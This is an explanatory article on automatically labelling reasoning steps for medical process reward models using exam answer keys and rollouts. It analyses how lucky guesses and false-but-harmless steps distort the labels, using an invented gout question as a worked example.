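# Using medical exam answer keys to label reasoning steps automatically

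## Medical exams, rollouts and step labels

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution, not just the solution as a whole. Developers use PRMs to check the reasoning of large language models and to train those models further. A PRM learns from many example steps that have already been labeled good or bad. In medicine, researchers often get these labels from multiple-choice exams. They have a language model continue from a given step many times, then label the step based on how often the model reaches the answer in the exam's key. No physician has to read the step, and it is still unclear whether steps credited this way are also good medicine.

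### The exam questions

A multiple-choice question has a stem, which is the question text, and several options. The answer key lists the option the exam counts as correct for each question. The wrong options are called distractors.

Most work on medical step labels draws on MedQA, a dataset introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) and assembled from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Its English part has 12,723 questions in the format of the US licensing exam, some from real exams and some from mock tests. Of these, 10,178 are for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. The question stems are long, averaging about 117 tokens. Of 100 questions that Jin and colleagues had classified, 98 described a patient and then asked for something like the most likely diagnosis or the best treatment. Treatment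 questions usually take two stages of reasoning, because the reader has to work out the diagnosis before choosing a drug.

MedQA has a four-option version and a slightly harder five-option version. Jin and colleagues made the four-option version by deleting one distractor at random from each US question, to stay within fair-use law. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered 70.9% of the questions correctly with four options and 65.2% with five. The best system of 2020 scored 36.7% with four options, where blind guessing gives 25%. By 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 94%.

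*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much larger than MedQA and has much shorter questions. Its 193,155 four-option questions come from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, AIIMS PG and NEET PG, and from mock tests for them. The 182,822 training questions all come from mock tests and online test series, while the development and test sets (4,183 and 6,150 questions) come from the real exams. The questions span 21 subjects and, unlike MedQA's, come with written explanations. The average stem is only about 13 tokens long, and a question that short can often be answered with a single fact, so there may be little step-by-step reasoning to label.

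### An example

The following question is invented, on the pattern of MedQA's patient cases.

> A 61-year-old man has had severe pain in his right big toe for 18 hours. He has stage 4 chronic kidney disease, with an estimated filtration rate of 24 mL/min/1.73 m² (a healthy young adult has 90 or more). He has no fever and no diabetes. The joint is red, swollen and very tender. Fluid from it contains needle-shaped, negatively birefringent crystals, and a Gram stain shows no bacteria. Which of the following is the most appropriate treatment for his pain now?
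>
> A. Allopurinol
> B. Ceftriaxone
> C. Indomethacin
> D. Prednisone
> E. Probenecid

The keyed answer is D. The four-option version might lack E. Suppose that a language model writes this reasoning chain, meaning a solution divided into steps that ends in an answer:

1. The sudden onset, the site and the crystals point to an acute attack of gout.
2. Indomethacin is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug and could further damage his kidneys, so C is a poor choice.
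3. Patients with kidney disease must never take allopurinol, so A is out.
4. Prednisone calms the inflammation without straining the kidneys. The answer is D.

A step counts as sound if it is medically true, relevant to the case and follows from the steps before it. Steps 1, 2 and 4 are sound. Step 3 is false, because doctors do prescribe allopurinol to people with kidney disease, usually starting at a low dose. Allopurinol is still the wrong choice here, because it lowers uric acid over weeks and does not relieve the pain of an attack already under way. Step 3 therefore rules out a wrong option for a false reason, and a doctor who believed it would withhold a useful drug from other patients. The chain also does not discuss options B or E.

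### Scoring whole chains and single steps

An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole reasoning chain. Its training label $y$ is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if not, and training pushes the model's score $r$, a number between 0 and 1, towards that label by minimising

$$L_{\text{outcome}} = -\left[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\right].$$

The loss is close to zero when the score agrees with the label and grows steeply when the model is confidently wrong. A PRM uses the same expression once per step, with a label $y_i$ and a score $r_i$ for each of the $K$ steps:

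$$L_{\text{process}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\right].$$

The gout chain ends on D, so an outcome reward model would be trained on it as a fully correct solution, despite the false claim. A PRM could in principle learn that step 3 is bad, but the formula doesn't define "bad". The PRM learns to predict the labels $y_i$, so its scores will measure soundness only if the labels do.

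To compare whole chains, developers reduce each chain's step scores to one number, often the lowest score. They can then sample N chains for a question and keep the answer from the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-N. The usual baseline is self-consistency, which samples several chains and takes the most common answer, without using a reward model.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made the first large-scale case for labelling steps, in mathematics. The researchers saw "no simple way to automate process supervision", so they paid people to mark each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. On recent science exams and mathematics competitions, with 100 sampled solutions per problem, their process reward model (PRM) picked a correct answer 72.9% of the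 time, compared with 63.8% for their outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

Medicine has no comparable supply, because the labeller has to be a careful clinician. Yun and colleagues, who call step-level supervision expensive and labour-intensive, had experts annotate 180 steps, from 30 chains on six questions, to check their own labels. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test set with 113,910 step labels, is the largest recent effort. It took 86 hospital physicians, who mostly reviewed errors that language models had planted in the chains rather than marking steps from scratch. On a subset that physicians labelled twice, blind, they agreed on 84.7% of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.69. Competent doctors therefore sometimes disagree about whether a step is sound, and having a second doctor label the same steps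 doubles the cost.

### Rollouts in place of physicians

The way around the cost came from mathematics too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". That is something a computer can estimate. Take the prefix, which is the question together with the reasoning chain up to and including the step. Have a language model, the completer, write N continuations from there, each running to a final answer. Each continuation is a rollout. If $a_j$ is the answer of rollout $j$ and $a^*$ is the keyed answer, the soft label of step $i$ is the share of rollouts that reach the key:

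$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The hard label only asks whether any rollout got there:

$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For step 3 of the gout chain, the prefix is the question plus steps 1 to 3, including the false claim about allopurinol in step 3. Suppose eight rollouts from this prefix end on D, D, C, D, D, E, D and D. Six of the eight match the key, so the soft label is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hard label is 1. The false step is therefore labeled as good by either measure. If only one rollout had ended on D, the soft label would have dropped to 0.125, but the hard label would still be 1.

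Wang and colleagues compared automatic labels with human judgement by marking 160 steps by hand, all from solutions to grade-school word problems. With four rollouts, hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. More rollouts made the hard labels worse, since each extra attempt is another chance to reach the right answer from a bad step. Soft labels moved closer to the human ones as N grew, but PRMs trained on the two kinds performed about equally well. On a harder benchmark of competition problems, the automatic labels produced a better PRM than Lightman and colleagues' human labels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much data, written by models closer to the ones they were testing.

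The 86% looks optimistic as a general figure. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with the human labels of Lightman and colleagues and found agreement on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which of seven completers wrote the rollouts. The largest completer did not produce the highest agreement. Agreement was probably lower partly because Lightman and colleagues deliberately collected solutions that were wrong but convincing. Still, the solutions were mathematical, and the method should work best in mathematics.

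Medical versions followed in 2025, beginning with *MedS3* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), and the approach is still in use. In November 2026, Zhong, Li and colleagues trained a PRM, in *MedCoast*, on sampled chains for about 103,000 questions, including MedQA and MedMCQA. They merged steps that say much the same thing, then scored each merged step by the share of endings reached from it that were correct and by how close it was to the nearest correct ending. Both measures depend on the final answer and don't involve checking whether the step itself is true.

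### Reaching the answer and being sound

A soft label estimates the probability that this completer, starting from this prefix, will end on the keyed option. A clinician reading the same step wants to know whether it is true, whether it bears on this patient and whether it follows. Xie and colleagues argue that the correctness of a step belongs to the reasoning itself and should not change with the model that continues it, whereas a rollout label does change. With a stronger completer, the label for step 3 of the gout chain might rise from 0.75 to 1.0, even though its claim about allopurinol would still be false.

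The procedure can mislabel a step in two ways. A false positive is an unsound step that it labels good, like step 3. A false negative is a sound step that it labels bad. Step 1 would be a false negative if a weak completer identified the gout but then chose indomethacin in all eight rollouts.

In mathematics the gap is narrower, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks for the thirteenth term of a sequence, which is −18. A flawed solution adds up the first six terms wrongly, derives the wrong difference between terms and arrives at −8. Because the answer could be any number, a solution with an error is unlikely to reach −18 by accident. Reaching it is therefore decent evidence that the steps were right, or at least that a later step repaired any mistakes. The evidence is far from perfect. Lightman and colleagues warn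 that automatic grading marks some solutions as correct even though they reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning. They suspected that such solutions were unusually common in their benchmark.

A medical exam question has four or five options, so a completer that picks at random will still match the key a quarter or a fifth of the time, and most completers do better than random even when their reasoning is poor. The false claim in step 3 doesn't steer a rollout away from D, and if anything makes D more likely by removing a distractor. The options also affect the label. Jin and colleagues deleted a distractor from each question, which left the medicine unchanged but gave rollouts one fewer wrong answer to pick. The same step, continued by the same completer, can therefore get a higher soft label in the four-option version than in the five-option one.

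Zheng and colleagues give a more worrying example than the allopurinol one. In one of their chains, the fifth step cites a result for AFP, a tumour marker in the blood, that appears nowhere in the case. Later steps build on the invented result, but the chain still selects the correct diagnosis, immature teratoma. Outcome labelling would therefore mark every step in the chain correct. Rollouts from the fifth step might well mark that step correct too, since the invented result did not stop this chain from reaching the right option. The error was planted, so the example doesn't show how often models invent results unprompted. On a ward, though, an invented blood test would be a serious failure whatever the final diagnosis.

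## Turning an exam question into step labels

Developers make a series of choices when turning an exam question into step labels, and each choice affects which false steps are labelled good. They choose the questions, sample reasoning chains, cut the chains into steps, run rollouts from each prefix, compare the answers with the key, convert the hit counts into labels and discard the labels they don't trust. In the Math-Shepherd recipe of Wang and colleagues, the reasoning chains are complete before any rollouts begin. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MedS³*, instead wrote and labelled the steps in a single tree search over medical questions. Most of the evidence about alternatives to their choices comes from mathematics.

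### Choosing questions

Jiang and colleagues began with about 8,000 items from 16 datasets in five medical domains, fewer items than MedQA's training set alone contains. They sampled the items with a curriculum strategy, which in machine learning usually means arranging material from easy to hard. A program must be able to check each answer by a fixed rule, and exam questions already meet that condition.

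A small, varied set of questions makes sense when each one takes a lot of computing. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which had the resources of Alibaba's Qwen team, used about 500,000 mathematics questions. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) sampled only 3,500 questions and produced 50,000 labelled steps. Three different models wrote the solutions, and the resulting PRM still picked correct answers more often than one trained on the much larger Math-Shepherd data.

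The difficulty of a question matters as well as its subject. If the completer picks D on the gout question every time from the stem and options alone, it will probably also pick D after almost any first step, and all the steps will get the same high value. If it never finds the answer, they will all get zero. Neither case helps train a PRM to distinguish between steps. Sun and colleagues took twice as many problems from each of the two hardest levels as from each of the three easier ones. All-zero values are less of a concern with exam questions, since a completer that guesses at random will still sometimes pick the correct option.

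### Sampling reasoning chains

Wang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of their models. Zhang and colleagues sampled six to eight, mixing models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters so that the solutions would differ. Sun and colleagues used three small models and kept two correct and six incorrect solutions per question, choosing the ones least similar in wording. Incorrect solutions are useful because they contain more bad steps to learn from. However, this method classifies solutions by their final answer. The gout chain ends on D, so it would be a candidate for one of the two "correct" places. With so few of these places, a medical dataset built this way would have few examples of false claims in chains that reach the right answer.

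MedS3 uses Monte Carlo tree search instead of sampling separate chains. The question is the root of the tree, each other node is a reasoning step, and a path from the root to a leaf is a complete chain. The search repeatedly picks a promising node, has the model write possible next steps, estimates their values from rollouts, and uses those estimates to update the values of the steps above them.

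Picking a node involves a trade-off between steps that have done well so far and steps that the search has hardly tried. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, give an explicit version for mathematics. At iteration $t$ their search goes to the continuation with the highest score

$$\pi_t = (1-w_t)\,Q + w_t\,U, \qquad w_t = e^{-t/T}.$$

$Q$ is larger when the hit share is high and the continuation is short. $U$ is a bonus for continuations with few visits, and $T$ sets how fast the bonus fades. At the start, the bonus's weight $w_t$ is 1 and only the bonus affects the search. By $t = 3T$, $w_t$ has fallen to 0.05, and the search mostly favors continuations with high $Q$.

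A tree is useful because several next steps share exactly the same history. If one continuation of "this is acute gout" has a value of 0.8 and another has 0.3, the difference must come from the new step or from chance. Jiang and colleagues also used the tree to train the model itself on chains ranked by their values. However, the search concentrates on branches where rollouts match the key, so if a model reaches the right option through poor reasoning, the search will produce more of that reasoning. Ma and colleagues' preference for short continuations could make this worse on an exam, where the shortest continuation goes straight to an answer letter.

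### Cutting chains into steps

Zhang and colleagues split solutions wherever the model left a blank line. This is easy, but it makes the size of a step depend on how the model formats its text. If the gout chain had steps 3 and 4 in one paragraph, a single label would have to cover both the false claim about allopurinol and the sound choice of prednisone. Splitting at every sentence can make steps too small. A sentence such as "He has stage 4 chronic kidney disease" only repeats the stem, but labeling it takes as many rollouts as labeling a sentence that decides the case.

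For a medical PRM, the natural step is one claim that a clinician could accept or reject, plus the reason given for it. The end of such a step is harder to detect automatically than a blank line. For tree search, developers also have to decide in advance where steps end, because the model must stop after each one so that the search can branch.

### Running the rollouts

In Math-Shepherd, each rollout writes out all the remaining reasoning. In MedS3, the model is instructed to answer without further reasoning, which takes far fewer tokens. Suppose a chain has eight steps of 50 tokens each, with the answer in the last one. Eight full rollouts from each of the first seven steps come to 56 rollouts and about 11,200 generated tokens, 28 times the length of the chain. Fifteen such chains for every question in MedQA's training set would take about 8.5 million rollouts and 1.7 billion tokens. If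 each rollout were only a ten-token answer, the total would drop to about 85 million tokens. Wang and colleagues list the computation required for rollouts among the limitations of their method.

Unlike a full continuation, an immediate answer gives the completer no chance to repair mistakes, so an error that points towards a wrong option is more likely to lower the value. But when the model answers immediately, it may fall back on its first impression of the question. This is a particular problem for early steps. Step 1 of the gout chain diagnoses gout, and the model must then choose a drug without writing anything about the patient's kidneys. If it picks indomethacin, a common treatment for gout in people with healthy kidneys, a sound diagnosis gets a low value. MedQA's two-stage treatment questions are especially prone to this problem.

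The number of rollouts determines how far a value can be trusted. For a true hit rate $v$ and $N$ independent rollouts, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{v(1-v)/N}$. At $v = 0.5$ that is 0.18 with the eight rollouts that Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used. MedS3 varies the number with the depth $k$ of the step in the tree:

$$L = \max\left(3, \frac{15}{k}\right).$$

A first step gets 15 rollouts, a third step gets 5, and every step from the fifth onwards gets 3. The corresponding standard errors are 0.13, 0.22 and 0.29. Running more rollouts on early steps is reasonable, since every chain in that part of the tree depends on them and the answer is usually less settled. However, the late steps, where a model compares the last two options, have the least precise estimates.

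Jiang and colleagues partly make up for this by averaging values back up the tree. If a step's own rollouts give 0.8 and two later steps have values of 0.4 and 0.6, an equally weighted average would be 0.6. The early step's value now draws on more rollouts, but it also depends on how well the search happened to continue. A good diagnosis gets a lower value if it is followed by two poor attempts at choosing a drug.

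Other researchers adjust the number of rollouts to the uncertainty. Ma and colleagues object to running 16 rollouts on every step regardless of need. Their method starts with 6 and sorts them into three groups by length and by the probability the completer assigned to its own text. It then adds rollouts to the groups whose share of correct answers is still uncertain, up to a total of 32. Sun and colleagues start with 16 rollouts from the question alone and add more until each completer has more than 10 correct ones. In mathematics, reaching that number is a sign that the completer can solve the problem. On a five-option exam question, a completer guessing at random would also reach it, after about 55 rollouts on average.

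### Choosing the completer

MedS3 uses one small model both to write the steps and to answer from them. Zhang and colleagues likewise used a completer the same size as the model that wrote the solution. A matched completer makes sense if the aim is to improve that particular model, because the values then measure what it can do from each point. It is less convincing as a measure of whether the reasoning is sound, because a small model may not have learned that kidney disease makes indomethacin risky, and it will then fail from prefixes that a physician would approve.

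A stronger completer should produce fewer of these false negatives. Wang and colleagues used LLemma 7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and found that larger completers gave labels closer to the human ones. The labels were markedly worse when the completer's training data left out the questions it was labelling. On a medical exam, familiarity with the questions can hurt too, because a completer that remembers the answer can give it after any step, even a wrong one. A strong completer can also reach the right answer despite an error that would have stopped a weaker one. Xie and colleagues' largest completer did not agree best with human labels, so the biggest model available may not be the best choice.

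Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak completer can make a PRM much less accurate on hard problems. They trained one PRM on hard labels from rollouts and another on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues, then tested whether each could find the first error in a solution or report that there was none. The rollout-trained PRM did better on grade-school problems, with an F1 score of 77.0 against 68.2 (F1 here combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions), but much worse on olympiad problems, with 17.9 against 50.7. It accepted only 28% of the fully correct olympiad solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels accepted 87%. A likely explanation is that the completer often failed to reach the right answer on hard problems even from sound steps, so the PRM learned to reject those steps. Difficult clinical questions could produce the same effect, although lucky guesses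 on a multiple-choice exam would hide some of it.

Sun and colleagues averaged the values from two completers, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, because the values differed considerably between models. Averaging reduces the effect of either model's quirks, but it doesn't help with gaps in medical knowledge that both share.

Sun and colleagues also save rollouts by looking only for the first wrong step, which they find by binary search. In an eight-step chain, they would test a step near the middle, then search the later half if the value there is still acceptable and the earlier half if not. This takes about three tests instead of up to eight. They start the search earlier in the chain on hard problems because they found that errors tend to come sooner there. Together with the flexible number of rollouts, this cut the computation needed for labelling by 64.39% compared with checking the steps in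 sequence.

Binary search works if a chain stays wrong after its first error. Sun and colleagues build this assumption into their labels, marking every step before the first error as correct and every later one as incorrect. Zhang and colleagues drop the later steps from the training data because they consider the validity of those steps irrelevant after an error. Both policies suit a calculation in which each line uses the one before. But medical exam reasoning often goes through the options one at a time, and the remarks may be independent. A chain could contain the false claim that ceftriaxone treats gout, followed by the correct observation that indomethacin could damage this patient's kidneys. The first policy would label that observation incorrect, and the second would discard it.

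### Comparing answers with the key

Exams are most convenient at this stage because the grading program only has to read a letter, whereas a program that grades mathematics has to recognise that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same answer. Developers still have to decide how to score rollouts that name two options or reach the length limit before naming any. If six of eight rollouts end on D and the other two never finish, the soft label is 0.75 when unfinished rollouts count as misses and 1.0 when the program ignores them. Asking for an immediate answer, as in MedS3, should make such cases rarer.

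### Converting hits into labels

The simplest conversions are the soft label and the hard label. Ma and colleagues train on soft labels so that values near 0.5 influence the PRM less than values near 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds on 3 million training examples and found little difference. After they filtered out about half the examples as unreliable, hard labels did substantially better. They attribute the first result to noise that masked the difference.

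Neither label takes account of how easy the question was to begin with. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the value $v_t$ after step $t$ by the value $v_0$ of the bare question, and label the step good if

$$\frac{v_t}{v_0} > 0.5.$$

They chose the threshold by looking at 1,000 steps with human labels. Some steps that people had marked wrong still had at least one successful rollout, so they would have counted as correct under the usual hard label. To compute a step's value, they weight each rollout by the logarithm of its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the completer, instead of taking the plain share of rollouts that succeed. They say this is meant to reduce the role of luck in small samples. But as printed, the formula gives more weight to improbable rollouts, which is the reverse of weighting by probability.

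Another option is to reward progress. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses a 2024 method by Setlur and colleagues as a baseline. The method combines the ordinary rollout value with a term for how much the step improved a second, reference model's chances of reaching the correct answer. A step that leaves those chances unchanged gets no extra reward, even if they were already high.

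MedS3's label rule also depends on changes in value, but in Equation 7 of their paper, Jiang and colleagues set each step's label from its own value and the values of the steps before and after it. A step where the value falls gets 0 if the value falls again at the next step, and 1 if it recovers. The rule also rounds any positive value up, so a step with a low but steady value counts as good.

The table compares this conversion with the others on three sequences of values, giving the label for the middle step in each. For the ratio rule, it uses plain hit shares and treats the first value as that of the question without any reasoning steps.

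| Values before, at and after the step | Soft label | Hard label | Change at the step | Ratio rule | MedS3 rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Jiang and colleagues penalise steps that lower the value because this can expose errors even in chains that end on the right answer. A hard label would not mark the middle step of the first sequence as bad, since some rollouts still succeed from there. If that step says prednisone would harm the patient's kidneys, and the next concludes that a short course of indomethacin is safer, both steps are bad and the value falls at each.

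There is also a statistical case for using both neighbours. Take three steps that each have a true value of 0.5, and estimate each value from five independent rollouts. The second estimate will be lower than the first about 38% of the time by chance alone. All three will come out in falling order only about 7% of the time. Requiring a second fall therefore protects many sound steps from a bad label that they would get through noise. (In MedS3 the averaging makes the values less independent, so the exact figures would differ.)

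The second sequence is harder to interpret. The middle step might be "Doctors often treat acute gout with indomethacin." This is true, but it draws rollouts towards option C until the next step mentions the kidney disease. In that case, a label of 1 is correct. But the middle step might instead be "This patient's kidneys can tolerate indomethacin," which is false, and the next step might correct it. The values could be the same, so the false step would also get a 1. Whether a step is sound depends on the case and on what came before it, so a label that changes with the next step can't be measuring soundness alone.

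The third sequence is the biggest problem for exams. With five options, blind guessing succeeds at a rate of 0.2. A chain that stays at 0.2 may contain nothing that helps the model answer, yet every step that stays at that value gets the label 1. Sun and colleagues' ratio rule has the same result, because 0.2 divided by 0.2 is 1.

The MedS3 rule would also miss the false claim in the original gout chain. If the values after its four steps were 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and 1.0, they would never fall, so the rule would give a 1 to the statement that kidney patients must never take allopurinol. In a chain that reaches the correct answer, the rule can find an error only if the error makes that answer less likely.

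Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that rollout values are not the best measure of a step. Zhang and colleagues add that a PRM trained on such values in effect becomes a value model, which predicts whether a solution will eventually succeed. MedS3 outscored earlier medical models on its benchmarks, but a good value model could achieve that too.

### Filtering the labels

Jiang and colleagues remove every tree whose leaves are all right or all wrong. In an all-wrong tree, sound steps would get low values merely because the model couldn't reach the right answer, so removing the tree avoids many false negatives. An all-right tree gives the PRM no failures to contrast with the successes. But questions that the model always answers correctly are good places to find false statements that don't make the answer wrong, and a physician reviewing only the remaining trees would miss them.

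Filters can also work on single chains or steps. Zhang and colleagues had a second language model read each solution and kept a chain only if that model and the rollouts placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of 860,000 examples remained. A PRM trained on them was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the rollout labels. Agreement with the second model matters because that model examines the content of the step. In medicine, Yun and colleagues go further and take their labels from a judge model that uses retrieved medical documents.

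*Athena* (2025), which deals with reasoning over images and text, describes a cheaper filter that needs no judge. It keeps a hard label only when a weak completer and a strong one agree on it. Because a hard label depends on the difficulty of the problem, the number of rollouts and the ability of the completer, a label that stays the same when the completer changes should be more reliable. In the paper's experiments, the filter significantly improved label quality. It would remove many cases in which only the strong completer could recover from an error, or only the weak one failed after a sound step. But on step 3 of the gout chain, both completers would probably still choose prednisone at least once, so the filter would keep the false step with its good label.

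## Estimating and correcting for lucky guesses

Comparing two completers removes some labels that depend on the completer's strength, but it doesn't remove hits that both get by luck, which are common on multiple-choice exams. Their number depends on $g$, the probability that a rollout with unsound reasoning picks the keyed option. Under blind guessing, $g$ is 0.25 with four options and 0.2 with five.

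### How guesses enter the labels

Suppose that a share $c$ of the rollouts from some prefix reason their way to the keyed option. The remaining share, $1-c$, don't, but each of those rollouts still hits the key with probability $g$. The expected soft label $v$ adds up the two kinds of hit:

$$v = c + (1-c)\,g.$$

A worthless prefix, from which no rollout reaches the key by reasoning ($c = 0$), still has an expected soft label of $g$. Guessing also shrinks the differences between useful prefixes. If $c$ is 0.2 after one step and 0.6 after another, the expected soft labels with five options are 0.36 and 0.68, so the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.32. With four options, the labels are 0.40 and 0.70, and the gap is 0.30.

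Guessing distorts hard labels much more. A single rollout misses the key with probability $(1-c)(1-g)$, and a hard label is 0 only if all $N$ rollouts miss. A worthless prefix therefore gets a hard label of 1 with probability

$$1-(1-g)^N.$$

The table gives this probability for blind, independent guesses.

| Options | $g$ | $N=4$ | $N=8$ | $N=16$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.25 | 68% | 90% | 99% |
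| 5 | 0.20 | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 34% | 57% | 81% |

A completer that can narrow five options down to three before guessing has a chance $g$ of 1/3 of guessing correctly, and the chance that at least one of eight independent rollouts does so is 96%.

On an exam, a hard label of 1 is weak evidence that a prefix is useful. Suppose there are five options and eight rollouts, and the completer reasons its way to the key from a useful prefix half the time and guesses otherwise. The useful prefix gets a label of 1 in 99.9% of cases, but a worthless prefix, from which the completer always guesses, also gets that label in 83% of cases. A hard label of 0 is more informative because it is 256 times as likely after the worthless prefix as after the useful one.

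In MedS3, the chance of a lucky label also depends on the step's position in the chain. With five options and independent guesses, a worthless step gets at least one hit about 96% of the time with the 15 rollouts that Jiang and colleagues give a first step, 67% with the 5 for a third step and 49% with the minimum of 3. Since one hit is usually enough for a label of 1, early steps can get more good labels than late ones just because they get more rollouts. PubMedQA, one of the 16 training datasets, has only three possible answers (yes, no and maybe), so even three rollouts give a worthless step a 70% chance of a hit.

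Averaging values up the tree makes lucky guesses a bigger problem. A step whose three rollouts all reach wrong answers still gets a positive value if a rollout from a later step in its branch reaches the correct one. One later step with three rollouts raises the chance of a positive value from 49% to 74%, and two such steps raise it to 87%. The penalty for falling values removes some of these positive labels.

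MedS3's filter drops trees whose leaves are all right or all wrong, which does little to remove independent guesses. If the model guesses at all eight leaves of a tree for a five-option question, all eight will be wrong only 17% of the time, and the filter will keep nearly all the other trees. The way Jiang and colleagues pick questions may even concentrate the guessing. They drop questions that the model always answers correctly and favour those with the lowest accuracy, limiting questions it never gets right to a third of the selection. A five-option question with 20% accuracy looks hard but solvable, although the model may simply be guessing.

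### Guesses that repeat

Language models rarely make random, independent guesses, although the table is calculated as if they did. A model that hasn't learned how kidney disease affects the treatment of gout will probably have the same bias towards indomethacin in every rollout.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* by asking small models the five-option questions in MedQA's test set ten times each. At a temperature of 0.7 (a setting for how random the sampling is), Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the same wrong option nine or ten times on 29% of the questions, or about two-thirds of all the questions it got wrong. A model guessing evenly among five options would give nine or ten identical answers on about two in 100,000 questions. Raising the temperature to 1.0 reduced the share only to 22%. The models had to name a letter before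 explaining their choice, which resembles MedS3's immediate answers. Rollouts with full written reasoning may vary more.

More accurate models don't necessarily vary more when they are wrong. The best medical model in the same experiment was 73% accurate at this temperature, and about four-fifths of its wrong answers were of the repeated kind. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports that JEV, a model that returns a probability for each option, answered 88% of 1,273 questions correctly and chose the same option in all three runs on 98% of the full set, so at least four-fifths of its errors must have repeated. Some models repeat their errors less often. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten trials on about a quarter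 of the questions they got wrong, and GPT-3.5 did so on none.

Suppose a completer knows nothing about a set of five-option questions but tends to repeat its answers. On each question it picks a favourite option 90% of the time and each of the other four 2.5% of the time. The favourite is the key on one question in five, so the average hit rate is still 0.2. With eight rollouts, 35% of worthless prefixes get a hard label of 1, compared with 83% when the hit rate is 0.2 on every question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that for a given average hit rate, the chance of at least one hit is greatest when the rate is the same on every question. The figures in the table are therefore upper limits if $g$ varies between questions and averages the value shown.

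The false positives that remain are harder to spot. On one question in five, the completer's preferred answer matches the key, so even a worthless prefix gets about seven hits out of eight and looks excellent. The same is true of any other step that doesn't change the preference. On the other four questions in five, the completer seldom hits the key even after a sound step, unless the step changes that preference. The steps for a given question are therefore labeled nearly all good or nearly all bad, whatever the chains contain.

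More rollouts don't average this error away. In logs from mathematics, Bay and Yearick found that repeated attempts at one question were almost independent, with a correlation of about 0.0007, once they allowed for that question's own success rate. Extra rollouts therefore make the estimate of a question's hit rate more precise, as the usual standard error formula predicts. But the completer's preference is part of that hit rate. In the example, a thousand rollouts would give a worthless prefix a precise but wrong label of about 0.9. Xie and colleagues likewise found that rollout labels differed substantially from human ones regardless of the number of rollouts.

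The success rates themselves differed greatly between questions. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, Bay and Yearick found that two attempts at the same question had a correlation $\rho$ of 0.41 to 0.61 when they pooled all the questions. For estimating an average over questions, $N$ attempts at each one are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts. At $\rho = 0.5$, eight attempts are worth 1.8. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives a more extreme case from questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. Two answers from the same model had errors that correlated at 0.906, so 30 answers were worth 1.10 independent ones. Anyone who wants to know a completer's average $g$ on an exam should thus use many questions with a few rollouts each.

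Repeated guesses can also make labels look reliable. A developer might run a second batch of eight rollouts and check whether the hit counts agree. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports such a check on medical and scientific prompts, with grading criteria in place of exam answers. The pass rates from two batches of eight correlated at 0.94 to 0.96 over all criteria, but at only 0.71 to 0.72 over the uncertain ones. A high overall correlation can therefore come largely from cases where a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. A completer that guesses the same option almost every time it sees a given exam question would do very well on this check.

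### Subtracting the guesses

Solving the first equation for $c$ gives the classical correction for guessing:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{v-g}{1-g}.$$

Some exams use the same rule when they deduct a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer to a five-option question. With $g = 0.2$, a soft label of 0.75 becomes 0.69 and a soft label of 0.2 becomes 0. The correction is useful when a dataset mixes questions with three, four and five options, because it puts their labels on one scale. It doesn't change the ranking of steps within a question, because it applies the same subtraction and division to every label.

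The correction also makes estimates from small samples noisier. With eight rollouts and $v = 0.5$, the standard error grows from 0.18 to 0.22. A worthless prefix will get two or more hits half the time, which leaves its corrected value above zero. If it gets no hits, its corrected value is −0.25. Replacing negative values with zero raises the average for worthless prefixes from zero to about 0.07.

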